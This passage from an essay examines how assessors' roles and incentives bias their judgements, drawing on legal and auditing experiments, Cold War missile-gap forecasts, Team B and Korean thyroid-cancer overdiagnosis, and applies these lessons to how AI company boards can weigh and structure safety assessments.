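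Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) found the same tendency at international debating competitions, where organisers assign the sides at random. Debaters became more convinced of the facts that favoured their side and more confident in its case. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after a full exchange of arguments and when the reward for accuracy was much larger.

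Auditors resemble safety evaluators more closely, because their job is to approve or reject someone else's claims. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five hypothetical cases that the accounting rules didn't clearly settle. Half read that the company under audit had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those hired by the investor. When asked for their own valuations, the company's auditors were again more generous, but that difference could have been due to chance.

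An auditor with a real client might shift further than these auditors did, because the manipulation was only a line in a questionnaire and they had reason to be careful. They had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

Moore and his co-authors then tested whether people believe their own slanted judgements. They recruited 112 members of the public to negotiate the sale of a company in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. Each agent advised their client, then gave the researchers a valuation that the client never saw. Agents earned an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of the figure from a panel of finance and accounting professors, who had valued the company at $14 million. The agents' valuations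 averaged $17.6 million for those representing sellers and $9.8 million for those representing buyers.

If the agents had only been exaggerating for their clients, their private valuations should have been close together. The agents knew they might be biased, but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, when their valuations were actually $4.2 million below the professors'.

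Surprisingly, the agents' private valuations did not differ significantly between those who earned a flat fee, those who earned more if their client got a good price, and those who could win future business from the client. So even agents with no money at stake took their client's side. In a third experiment, all the agents earned a flat fee, and the two sides' valuations still differed, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million.

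A role effect would therefore probably remain even if a company paid its safety team in cash instead of shares. But the experiments don't show that money is harmless. Only 56 people played agents in the second experiment, about nine for each combination of role and pay, and they stood to gain a few dollars. Nobody has offered experimental subjects a stake like those that senior staff hold in AI companies.

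### Reading the evidence before learning the side

The most useful experiment for someone designing an assessment varies when people learn their role. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, based it on a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. In each pair of participants, one played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew the other had read them. Each predicted what the judge had awarded, and then they tried to agree on a settlement.

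Some pairs learned their roles before reading the testimony and the others afterwards. The pairs who learned their roles first disagreed more about the likely award and settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements among pairs who knew their roles from the start, though the effect was substantially smaller than in the original.

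The likely explanation is that people who already have a side interpret each fact in its favour as they read. Someone who represents the motorcyclist reads a vague statement about the car's speed as evidence that the driver was going too fast, and remembers it that way. A reader without a side has no reason to prefer that interpretation. If they are assigned a side later, they have already formed an opinion, which limits the role's influence.

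Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found that background information about a labour dispute increased the difference between what the two parties considered fair. Extra information gives people who already have a side more evidence to choose from. A board that doubts its safety team's verdict may therefore gain little by asking the same team to gather more material.

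Asking people to be objective also seems to do little. Spamann reminded some of the students, just before they made their predictions, that they were now neutral observers instead of advocates. The gap between the sides was 26 percentage points with the reminder and 31 without it. That difference could easily be chance, but so few students saw the reminder that the study could have missed a sizeable effect. Short told some mock experts about an expert witness's duty to the court, which did not reduce their bias, but only 38 people took part.

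A more elaborate method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, also failed when Otzipka and Volbert tested it. In this technique, developed for intelligence analysts, participants list the evidence, mark whether each item fits each explanation, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. Using it did not significantly change either the ratings or the choice of evidence. The person filling in the table still decides what counts as evidence and what fits, even if the table looks rigorous.

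Two methods have done better in experiments with non-lawyers. Spamann reports that Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) eliminated the bias by asking participants to write down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Mark Schweizer eliminated it by asking people for each input to a probability calculation separately and then showing them the result. A safety team could likewise state how often a dangerous model would pass its tests and how often a harmless one would, before anyone combines the two figures into a verdict. Law students were biased even though they routinely weigh opposing arguments, so a general habit of seeing both sides is probably not enough.

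### Doctors, training and selection

Medicine has some of the best-known examples of experts favouring their own side, but they are harder to interpret because nobody assigns doctors to a speciality at random. In 2000 Fowler and colleagues published a survey of American urologists, who operate on prostate cancer, and radiation oncologists, who treat it with radiation. For the same kinds of patient, the urologists mostly preferred surgery, while most of the radiation oncologists thought radiation worked just as well.

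Norris and colleagues (2012) compared guidelines on whether women in their forties should have routine mammograms. Panels that included a radiologist tended to recommend routine screening, and the panels that did not recommend it consisted mostly of primary care doctors. The study compared few guidelines, so the pattern could be partly due to chance.

Income could explain both findings, but so could training. Surgeons spend years learning what surgery can do, and they see patients recover after it but seldom follow those who chose radiation. Another possible explanation is that people who already believe in surgery are more likely to become surgeons. A salary that doesn't depend on the number of operations would weaken the financial motive, but it wouldn't change what a surgeon has learned or believed since medical school.

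Forensic psychology gives a rough idea of how much the role itself contributes. Short describes an earlier study in which Murrie and colleagues compared PCL-R scores from opposing experts in 23 real Texas trials. The gap was larger than in their experiment (d = 1.03, against 0.55 to 0.85). If the two studies were comparable, the role alone would account for between half and four-fifths of the gap in court. They are not fully comparable, because real experts have more contact with the lawyers and often see different information, but the results suggest that role and selection both matter.

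Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, also found direct evidence of selection. Neal asked 206 forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases. About 68% would work for any of the defence, the prosecution or the court, and 20% would refuse everyone. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and nobody would do the reverse. That 9% opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. Those who refused everyone were also more opposed than those who would work for anyone, so their refusal left the remaining pool a little more favourable to executions.

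Medical guideline organisations have rules for using experts who have conflicts of interest. Under standards that the US Institute of Medicine set in 2011, candidates disclose their interests before joining a panel, members with conflicts should be no more than a minority, and the chair should have no conflicts. The institute recognised that a panel may need specialists who earn much of their income from the treatment under review. The Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline organisations, published principles in 2015 under which experts with conflicts can contribute to the discussion, but nobody with a direct financial conflict should help decide the direction or strength of a recommendation.

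Separating advice from the decision would suit AI companies, where the people who know most about a model usually own shares in its developer. They could explain the test results and answer questions, then leave while a panel decides the risk rating. This would address their financial interest, but the panel could still be one-sided if all its members had trained in the same place or held the same view of AI before joining.

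### From an afternoon to a career

The experiments lasted between half an hour and a few days, while a safety researcher may spend ten years at one company. There is some evidence that the role effect doesn't keep growing. One of Spamann's classes learned its roles five days before the hearing and was about as biased as the classes that learned theirs on the day. Spamann also cites a study by Eigen and Listokin, which found similar bias in law students who had spent a median of more than 30 hours over several weeks on a competition case. But a student competition lasting several weeks is weak evidence about the effect of years in a job.

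A career adds pressures that were absent from the experiments. The forensic experts met their supposed employer for only 15 minutes, and all read the same files. Members of a safety team may be reluctant to disappoint colleagues, lower the value of their shares or contradict their past statements. They also often decide which tests to run, and the experiments didn't measure how an assessor's role affects the search for evidence. The total distortion over a career could therefore well be larger than in the experiments.

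Long loyalty to a method also seems to shift judgement. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) compares studies of three instruments for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, including a version of the Static-99. Scores correlated with actual reoffending at 0.37 in studies by the instruments' developers and at 0.28 in studies by other researchers. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* covers 240 trials and finds larger benefits where the researchers favoured the treatment. The odds ratio (a measure of how much the treatment changes the odds of a good outcome) was on average 1.31 times as large in those trials.

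People who invent an instrument or a therapy may report better results with it than others do because they are biased or because they use it more skilfully. For an AI company, the closest parallel is a team that tests a safeguard it designed. Its results may look better than an outsider's because it is biased or because it runs the test properly. Having someone with the same instructions repeat the test would help to distinguish the two explanations.

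The direction of the effect is also less certain in an AI company. Experimenters give each person one side, and in court it is obvious which answer the prosecution wants. But a safety researcher's unit and employer want opposite answers, and the experiments don't show which loyalty will affect the researcher's judgement more, so a board still needs the table of incentives.

### Allowing for the role effect

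A board can start by checking whether a role effect of realistic size would change its decision. In the company sale, the average valuation from sellers' agents was about 1.8 times that from buyers' agents in the first version and 1.5 times in the second. Suppose a board will delay a release if the risk of serious harm is at least 10%, and a team with reasons to play down the danger estimates 4%. Multiplying by 1.8 gives 7.2%, which is still below the threshold. If the team had estimated 6%, the result would be 10.8%, and the board should get another assessment before deciding. The factor comes from members of the public who were valuing a company, so it is only a starting point. If even a factor of three wouldn't change the decision, the board can turn to other concerns.

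The allowance should be larger where scoring leaves more room for judgement. Whether a model completed 30 of 50 hacking tasks is mostly a factual question, like whether an offender has past convictions. Whether the model's help would make a difference to a real attacker takes more judgement, like whether an offender is superficially charming. A safety report often combines both kinds of claim in one verdict. The board should ask for them separately and spend most of its money for second opinions on the claim that takes more judgement. It can also reduce the room for judgement in that claim by having the team define meaningful help in writing before the tests begin.

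The other rule is to have assessors read the evidence before they know whom the answer serves. At an AI company this could work as follows:

1. Someone outside the assessing team prepares a file of test results and removes the model's name, the planned release date and the name of the executive who wants the assessment.
2. Each assessor reads the file alone and records a probability of serious harm, the main reasons for it and the strongest evidence against it.
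3. The assessors then learn which model it is and what decision depends on their answer.
4. They may revise their estimates, but the board receives both versions and an explanation of any change.

An assessor might have a good reason to revise an estimate, such as knowing about a flaw in an earlier version of the model. But if revisions nearly always bring estimates closer to what management wants, the board has better evidence of a role effect in its own staff than any experiment on law students could provide.

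The file must still describe who will use the model and with what safeguards, because the risk depends on both. Employees will also know that the model is probably their own company's, and may recognise it from the results. Mixing in files on older models and on competitors' models would make guessing harder. An outside evaluator can work more independently if an intermediary sends the file without revealing whether the developer, a regulator or an insurer is paying. Someone also needs to check the work of the person who prepares the file, since a preparer who knows which answer the company wants could skew the file by leaving out a test.

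## Comparing assessors with opposed interests: lessons from military intelligence

A board can't easily run an experiment on its own assessors, but it can sometimes compare assessors who want different answers. Once it has worked out who gains from which answer, it can check whether each assessor's estimate favors their own interests and, when the truth comes out, measure how far off each estimate was. The last step matters because assessors with opposed interests can give similar estimates that are all badly wrong.

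Few organisations keep the records needed to compare assessors with opposed interests. American military intelligence did during the Cold War, when rival agencies recorded separate forecasts of the same numbers, which historians could later check against the actual figures.

### The missile forecast of February 1960

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Many Americans came to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviets would have far more ICBMs than the US, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

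The CIA, the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence branches of the Army, Navy and Air Force forecast the size of the Soviet missile force in joint papers called National Intelligence Estimates. An agency that disagreed could add a footnote. The February 1960 estimate, NIE 11-8-59, began an open dispute among the agencies. Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap* compares the estimate's forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have. The last two columns below divide each forecast by that number, using the midpoint of the range for the joint forecast.

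| | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual launchers | Joint ÷ actual | Air Force ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 | 42.5 | 46.3 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 | 7.9 | 10.1 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 | 4.4 | 7.0 |

For mid-1961, the Air Force's figure was within the joint range. For mid-1962, it was 347 launchers too high, but the joint midpoint was also 262 too high, so the agencies shared about three-quarters of the Air Force's error. For mid-1963, the Air Force was 549 too high and the joint midpoint was 309 too high, so the shared portion was 56%. The Air Force's additional error grew the further ahead it forecast, but most of its error was also in the joint forecast. A president who rejected the Air Force's forecast and trusted the joint one would still have expected more than four times as many launchers in mid-1963 as the Soviets had.

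### Did the forecasts follow the interests?

The Air Force ran America's long-range bombers and ICBMs, so it stood to gain from a large Soviet threat. Petersen (2011), in *Legacy of Ashes, Trial by Fire*, describes how the Air Force used the supposed gap to lobby for more ICBMs. The Army and Navy competed with it for money. If self-interest drove the forecasts, the Air Force's should have been high and the Army's and Navy's low.

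The low end of the joint range for Soviet missiles assumed that one factory was making them, and the high end assumed two. The Army and Navy chose the low end. The Air Force chose the high end up to mid-1961 and went above it for later years. In the next estimate, in August 1960, the Air Force forecast 700 launchers for mid-1963, the director of the CIA forecast 400, and the Army and Navy forecast 200. Parkinson and Potter conclude that the 36 dissenting footnotes in that document supported the services' short-term interests.

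But the State Department, which had no missiles to buy, also chose the high end in February, and in August it took a position between those of the CIA director and the Air Force. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, State's intelligence staff gave estimates nearly as high as the Air Force's during the missile gap years. The Navy's forecast was low, which is also hard to explain by its interests. It was developing Polaris, a missile carried by submarines, which are much harder to destroy than land bases, so a large Soviet missile force would have strengthened the case for Polaris.

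The agencies also disagreed about what the Soviets wanted. Most thought Moscow was building enough missiles to deter an American attack, or to strike first if it believed one was coming. Major General James Walsh, the head of Air Force intelligence, thought the Soviets wanted decisive superiority. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, told his director that disagreement over Soviet aims was the main reason for the controversy. Someone with Walsh's view would forecast more missiles even if he never thought about budgets, though years in the Air Force may have helped form that view. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* accepts that the Air Force benefited from inflated estimates, but says firm conclusions about its motives are hard to reach.

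The historians also have interests. Parkinson and Potter were CIA analysts, Garthoff had been a CIA estimator, and the agency published both accounts. Both are more favourable to the CIA than to the Air Force. Their launcher counts are safer to rely on than Garthoff's judgement that the CIA was the agency least influenced by institutional interest.

### Why everyone was wrong together

The agencies knew very little about the Soviet programme, and they filled the gaps with the same assumptions. They leaned towards the worst plausible case because they thought an overestimate would only waste money, while an underestimate could lose a war. They also expected the Soviets to deploy large numbers of their first ICBM, the SS-6, because the Soviets kept testing it. But the SS-6 was bulky and hard to handle, and Moscow had decided to wait for a better missile.

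Analysts also reasoned from what the United States would do. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), which draws on the historian Lawrence Freedman, attributes forecasts of 500 new Soviet missiles a year to extrapolation from American economic capacity.

The same habit also led the agencies to underestimate. In February 1960 they expected the Soviets to stop at about 250 launchers for shorter-range missiles, which could reach Europe and Asia but not the United States. The Soviets built 709, nearly three times as many, while the agencies' forecast for intercontinental missiles was more than four times too high. A general wish to make the Soviets look dangerous would have pushed both forecasts up. Garthoff explains the errors by arguing that American analysts cared most about weapons that could cross the ocean and assumed the Soviets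 did too.

Comparing rivals' assessments can't expose an error they all share. The three military services competed over how to divide the defence budget, but a bigger Soviet threat could increase the budget for all of them. When assessors with opposed interests agree, a board should still ask whether they used the same sources and whether they share any interests.

### What settled the dispute

The first useful check was a count of missile tests. In November 1958 a panel of missile experts led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft knew of 10 Soviet tests and expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviets were working at a deliberate pace, and the agencies, including the Air Force, dropped the idea of a Soviet crash programme.

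The count persuaded people because the panel had recorded its expectation in advance. By contrast, the agencies could interpret a long pause in Soviet missile tests in whatever way suited them. The Air Force thought the Soviets had stopped testing because the missile worked and they were already deploying it. The CIA, Army and Navy thought the Soviets had stopped because the missile didn't work properly.

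Even the panel's revised estimate, that the Soviets could have 400 to 500 missiles in service by late 1962, was far too high. Inlow tried to work out what building such a force would look like from outside. Judging by American experience, it would take up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and nobody could find signs of anything on that scale.

The Air Force had a long list of suspected launch sites that it had not shared. In early 1960 an interagency committee demanded the list. Its chairman, Colonel Earl McFarland, was acting against the interest of his own service, the Air Force. A working group with members from several agencies then reviewed about 95 locations. It confirmed one, the known test range, rated four as possible and twelve as undetermined, and doubted or rejected the rest.

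NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* is a memoir by the group's member from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. He recalls reviewing all the evidence on about six sites a day, and says the members managed to set their agencies' positions aside. He is praising his own group, but reviewing the sites individually had an obvious advantage. An Air Force officer could defend a large total indefinitely, but had more trouble defending the inclusion of a particular site when nothing was there.

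The review still didn't end the argument. The Air Force correctly replied that the U-2, the American spy plane, had not covered much of the Soviet Union. The Soviets shot down a U-2 that May, which ended the flights, and by August the forecasts were further apart than before. The working group had rejected weak evidence of launch sites, but couldn't show what was in the places nobody had photographed.

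Satellites returned their first usable pictures in August 1960 and much better ones from June 1961. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who was spying for the West, also reported that the missile gap was a hoax. In September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force still expected a much faster build-up than the other agencies did, because photographs of launch sites couldn't show how many more the Soviets intended to build.

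### Replacing rivals with a single agency

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, wanted one set of estimates he could plan with. He opened the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) on 1 October 1961 to remove the services' bias from military estimates and to stop the services duplicating each other's work. Until then, up to six parts of the Pentagon could each present their own view when the intelligence agencies met to agree an estimate, and the DIA was meant to speak for all of them instead.

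The services were reluctant to send their best people and slow to hand over resources, so the centre meant to combine their analysis opened in 1963 instead of July 1962. Some naval intelligence staff called themselves the "Naval Resistance Forces" and tore down the DIA's door signs at night. The services kept their seats on the board that approved joint estimates until 1964, and could still register dissents afterwards.

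The new agency had some early success. In September 1962 one of its analysts, Colonel John Wright, noticed that three anti-aircraft missile sites in western Cuba had nothing obvious to protect. His work led to the U-2 flight that found Soviet nuclear missiles there, although the DIA's own estimates office had not believed him. During the naval blockade that followed, the DIA failed to arrange for boarding parties to gather intelligence from Soviet ships, because nobody would agree that it had the authority. Petersen calls this a mixed start. He wrote his history for the DIA, so his criticisms are statements against interest.

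A merger can also lose information. If the DIA had existed in August 1960 and had averaged the Army and Navy's forecast of 200 launchers with the Air Force's 700, it would have predicted 450 for mid-1963. That was about five times the true number, while the Army and Navy's forecast was about twice the true number. McNamara would have had a single figure to plan with, but it would have been less accurate than the Army and Navy's, which was available in a footnote. A company that merges two risk teams should therefore let members who disagree record their own estimates.

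### When the higher estimate was closer

Anyone who ignored the Air Force because of the missile gap would have made worse forecasts over the next few years. In October 1964 the agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1970, while the Air Force forecast 600 to 900. The actual number was 1,371. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, the agencies underestimated the number of launchers in the 1960s by about as much as they had overestimated it before, though the later error was a much smaller share of the total force.

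The main error was again an assumption about Soviet aims. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* shows that in March 1963 the agencies saw no evidence that the Soviets were trying even to match American numbers. The agencies then assumed that the Soviets would be satisfied with enough missiles to deter an attack, and kept forecasting too few until the late 1960s.

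The two forecasts give a rough idea of how much the Air Force's position mattered. Its forecast for mid-1963 was 1.6 times the joint midpoint, and the midpoint of its forecast for mid-1970 was 1.4 times the joint one. The joint midpoint itself was 4.4 times too high for 1963 and 2.5 times too low for 1970. The gap between the Air Force and the rest was therefore fairly steady, and much smaller than the error they shared. Two forecasts with different time horizons can't establish a rule, but they are a good reason not to focus only on correcting for motive.

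Suppose an AI company's safety team puts the risk of serious harm at 8% and its product team puts it at 5%. The board might compromise on about 6%. If the two teams shared an error as large as the one about missiles in mid-1963, the true figure could be as low as 1.5% or as high as 25%. Only the higher figure would call for holding back the model, and the board can't tell from the teams' disagreement which is closer to the truth.

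### Team B: a challenge from one side

By the mid-1970s, the low forecasts of the previous decade had made many people suspect that the CIA was complacent. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let panels of outsiders challenge its estimates using the same secret evidence. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the best-known panel, Team B, which examined Soviet aims. The organisers chose members who already took a darker view of the Soviets than the CIA did. Team B concluded that the agencies had badly underestimated the Soviet drive for superiority and Moscow's willingness to consider fighting and winning a nuclear war.

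One member, Daniel Graham, had represented the Army on the first group that checked the Air Force's suspected missile sites in 1960 and found only the test range. So he could reject an alarming claim, but by 1976 both the question and his role were different.

Team B had good reason to attack the forecasts of the 1960s, but it could treat missing evidence as a sign of danger. When it found no evidence that the Soviets had a new way to detect submarines without sound, it suggested that they might already have deployed one in secret. The Air Force had reasoned similarly about missing launch sites. Under this reasoning, no search can count against the alarm, because finding a weapon and failing to find one both support it.

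Later evidence on Soviet aims is mixed but mostly unfavourable to Team B. History News Network quotes a study which found that American analysts tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness and underestimate how far Soviet leaders were deterred from using nuclear weapons. Interviews with former Soviet officials support this, but also suggest that Soviet leaders sought parity or even superiority because they felt inferior.

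The exercise would have been badly designed even if Team B had been right, because nobody set up a Team C to argue that the CIA was exaggerating the threat. Suppose the CIA makes two forecasts of 100 missiles, and the true numbers are 150 and 50. A team that looks only for underestimates may correct the first, but nobody corrects the second, so the average forecast rises whether or not it was already too low.

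In the late 1970s many Americans feared that the Soviets could destroy about 90% of America's land-based ICBMs by firing as few as 210 of their own. A Team C could have replied, as *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) does, that America's submarines and bombers, with any surviving ICBMs, could still have destroyed more than 70% of the Soviet economy's value. Even a correct forecast of missile losses would therefore not have shown that the Soviets could safely attack.

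### Paying two sides to disagree

In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole worked out when a decision-maker does better with two opposed advocates than with one impartial investigator. In a simplified version of their argument, set in an AI company, the board plans by default to release a new model to a few trusted customers. It holds the model back if it gets solid evidence only of danger, and releases it to everyone if it gets solid evidence only of safety. If it gets both or neither, it keeps to the default.

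Each search for evidence takes $12,000 worth of the investigator's effort and succeeds 40% of the time. The board can't see how hard anyone searches, so it pays a bonus that depends on the decision.

If one investigator is assigned both searches, the board might pay the bonus whenever the evidence moves it away from the default. One search gives the investigator a 40% chance of the bonus. Doing both raises the chance only to 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because if both succeed, the findings cancel out and the board stays with the default. The bonus has to be at least $150,000 for the extra eight percentage points to justify $12,000 of effort.

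Now suppose the board gives each search to a different advocate, who earns a bonus only if the decision goes their way. If both search, each has a 24% chance of winning (0.4 × 0.6). An advocate who doesn't search has no chance, so a bonus of $50,000 is enough to get both to search. The board expects to pay $24,000 in total, compared with $72,000 for the single investigator. If each search succeeded half the time, a second search would not raise the single investigator's chance of a bonus, so no bonus of this kind would get the investigator to do both.

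The result holds only if both advocates have access to the evidence, the board can check what they present, each advocate gains from winning, and the judge has no stake in the answer. Dewatripont and Tirole also recognise that advocates may hide evidence that hurts their own case, which does less damage if the other side can find it independently.

Neither military case met these conditions. In 1960 the Air Force kept its list of sites to itself until the committee demanded it. Some of the judges also had a stake in the outcome. Lyndon Johnson chaired the Senate hearing where the CIA director defended the February forecast, and Stuart Symington questioned the director. Both sought the Democratic presidential nomination that year, and a missile gap would have embarrassed the Republican administration. In 1976 both teams saw the same evidence, but nobody was assigned to argue that the threat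 was smaller than the CIA thought.

### A two-sided review inside an AI company

Many AI companies already ask a "red team" to look for ways a model could cause harm. This is a good way to find faults, but it has the same limitation as Team B if the board treats the result as an overall estimate of risk. The case that the risk is low usually comes from executives who want to release the model, and they may make it in private, where nobody can challenge it.

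For an important release, the company could appoint two small teams, one to argue that the model is too dangerous to release and the other to argue that it is safe enough. Both would get the same access to the model, the same computing budget and the same records. They would record every test they start in a shared log, including tests they abandon, so that neither could hide a bad result.

Share ownership makes it harder to reward the two sides equally. If a delay would cost the advocate for holding the model back $30,000 in share value, a $50,000 bonus for winning would be worth only $20,000 to them. In the example above, the bonus would have to rise to $80,000 to justify the search. The other advocate might need less than $50,000, because a successful release could raise the value of their shares. It may be simpler to appoint an outsider with no shares to argue for holding the model back.

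The advocates shouldn't vote on the decision, because they may come to believe their own side, as the debaters and law students did. The executive who promised customers a release date shouldn't be the judge either.

Before any testing, each team should write down what it expects to find if it is right, as the Hyland panel did with missile tests. For example, the team arguing that the model is dangerous might predict that it will help novices complete at least 30 of 50 steps in a hacking exercise, while the other team predicts fewer than 10. The board should spend most of its testing money where the predictions differ most. If the teams make the same predictions about every affordable test, more testing won't settle the dispute, and the board will have to decide how much uncertainty it can accept.

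The board also needs someone to look for assumptions that both teams share. Both might assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers. They could then agree on a risk of 2% and both be badly wrong, just as the Army, Navy and Air Force all wrongly expected the Soviets to deploy the SS-6 widely. A neutral outsider could list these assumptions and say which ones anyone has checked.

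A full contest like this would take weeks and occupy people the company needs elsewhere. When the board has only a few days, it can use the method of the 1960 working group. Someone lists every piece of evidence behind the alarm and the reassurance, and a small group from both sides reviews the items one at a time. The group won't resolve every disagreement, but the board will learn which items still have support after both sides have examined them.

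## Checking whether a unit grows on its own findings

A safety unit can be right about every problem it reports and still give its board a false idea of whether the danger is growing. This can happen when the board bases the unit's size on the number of findings. A larger unit searches more and finds more, so the board sees a rising count and approves more staff, and the count rises again.

### How findings turn into posts

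Suppose ten staff check an AI company's models, each finds five problems a year, and the company adds one post for every 25 findings. The 50 findings in the first year bring two new posts. Twelve staff then find 60 problems, and so on. If each person finds f problems a year and the company adds a post for every k findings, the unit's yearly growth is

f/k = 5/25 = 20%

After ten years the unit has 62 staff, who report 310 problems a year. That is six times as many as at the start, although the models still contain the same number of problems. The hiring rule is enough to produce this increase even if, unlike the bureau head in Niskanen's model, nobody in the unit wants a larger budget.

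In practice, the easy problems run out. Suppose there are 200 problems to find each year, and every extra ten staff find a quarter of the problems the others missed. Ten staff then find 50, twenty find 88, and forty find 137, so findings per person drop from 5 to 4.4 to 3.4. If a tenth of the staff also leave each year, growth stops at about 69 people, who find about 172 of the 200.

The larger unit may be well worth its cost, because it misses only 28 problems and the original missed 150. But the board would be wrong to read the rise from 50 to 172 findings as a sign that the models had become more dangerous. The unit can also start growing again if staff begin to count things they used to ignore, since there are then more than 200 problems to find.

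A board can often tell these explanations apart by looking at more than the count:

| Why the count rises | Findings per hour of search | Share that are serious, on a fixed scale | Harm recorded by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger has grown | Up | Steady or up | Up, unless the unit's fixes prevent it |
| More staff are searching | Steady, then down | Usually down | Flat, or down if the findings matter |
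| Staff count smaller problems | Up | Down | Flat |

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

The clearest real case comes from medicine, where someone outside the clinic records the deaths. South Korea's national cancer screening programme, launched in 1999, left out thyroid cancer, but clinics offered an ultrasound scan of the neck as an extra for $30 to $50. Ahn, Kim and Welch described what followed in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014. In The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*, Welch explains that clinics had an incentive to offer the scan because they already owned the machines, patients paid for it themselves, and the lumps it revealed led to biopsies that brought in more money.

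Diagnoses rose 15-fold in two decades, while the death rate stayed flat. The death rate should have risen if the disease itself had become 15 times as common, or fallen if the scans had been catching cancers that would otherwise have been fatal. Welch and his co-authors concluded that most of the new patients had tumours that would never have caused symptoms.

Deaths could also have stayed flat if a real rise in cancer had offset the lives that screening saved. *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer “epidemic” in South Korea* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2016) provides evidence against this. It examined the medical records of 5,796 patients diagnosed in 1999, 2005 or 2008. Tumours under 20 mm accounted for 94.4% of the increase between 1999 and 2008. Screening found 0.27 tumours under 10 mm per 100,000 people in 1999 and 15 in 2008. Tumours of 30 mm or more that doctors found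 because of symptoms did not become more common.

Thyroid cancer diagnoses were most common in the income group that was screened most, but deaths were not. According to *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, people with high incomes had more screening, diagnoses and surgical complications, but people with low incomes were more likely to die of the disease. For lung cancer and stroke, by contrast, people with high incomes had both fewer cases and fewer deaths.

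The choice of severity scale mattered a great deal. Park and colleagues also sorted tumours by stage, or how far they had spread. "Regional" tumours, which had reached nearby tissue or lymph nodes, made up 61.6% of the increase. Many tiny tumours counted as regional because they had already reached a lymph node, and cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body hardly increased. A health official who looked only at stage could still have concluded that the disease was becoming more aggressive. A safety team's grades can mislead in the same way if a grade that sounds serious includes many problems that never do harm.

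The extra findings led to surgery that harmed patients. About two-thirds of the patients had their whole thyroid removed and needed hormone replacement for life. Among more than 15,000 who had surgery, 11% were left with damage to the glands that control calcium in the blood, and 2% with a paralysed vocal cord.

### What happened when doctors questioned the scans

In 2014 a group of Korean doctors urged the public, in print and on television, to stop having the scans. Thyroid operations fell by 35% over the following year, according to the medical news site MDedge. The drop fits a tidy account in which scanning grew because of its own findings and stopped once critics exposed this.

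*Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021) reports that diagnoses rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 63.4 in 2012, then began to fall before the public argument started. The paper suggests that a change in guidelines may have caused the fall. In 2010 Korean specialists advised against taking needle samples from most lumps smaller than 5 mm, and one large hospital had been finding fewer such cancers since 2009. If so, a rule about which findings to pursue had already begun to reduce diagnoses, and the public appeal sped up the decline.

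Oh and colleagues also found that mortality was not quite flat. The death rate had been falling slowly since 2002 among men and 2004 among women, and cancers with distant spread had been declining since 2010. Early detection may therefore have helped some patients, though it can't have helped most of those it labelled as ill.

A later study raises the opposite worry, that doctors now miss dangerous cancers. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) followed 434,228 patients in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*. The annual death rate from thyroid cancer was 0.76 per 1,000 patients for those diagnosed in 2013 and 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018.

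This is the death rate among diagnosed patients, so it depends on how many harmless cancers doctors find. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous cancer and two die each year, the rate is 0.2%. If doctors then stop diagnosing half of the 980 harmless cases, the same two deaths occur among 510 patients, and the rate nearly doubles although nobody's risk of dying has changed.

That effect probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Diagnoses fell from 91.9 to 50.6 per 100,000 in this study's data, which alone would multiply the death rate among patients by about 1.8, but the rate rose by a factor of about 3.6. Part of the remainder may come from shorter follow-up, because the records ended in 2019 and the most aggressive cancers kill soon after diagnosis. Kim and colleagues think doctors may have overlooked some high-risk patients, but their data didn't include the type or stage of the tumours.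 They also cite earlier work showing that deaths in the whole population kept falling after diagnoses dropped. Thyroid cancer usually grows slowly, so any harm from less screening could take many years to appear.

Harm per reported problem is a safety unit's equivalent of deaths per patient. A team can lower this figure just by reporting many trivial problems. Harm per model in use, or per million users, is harder to manipulate because the team doesn't control the number of models or users.

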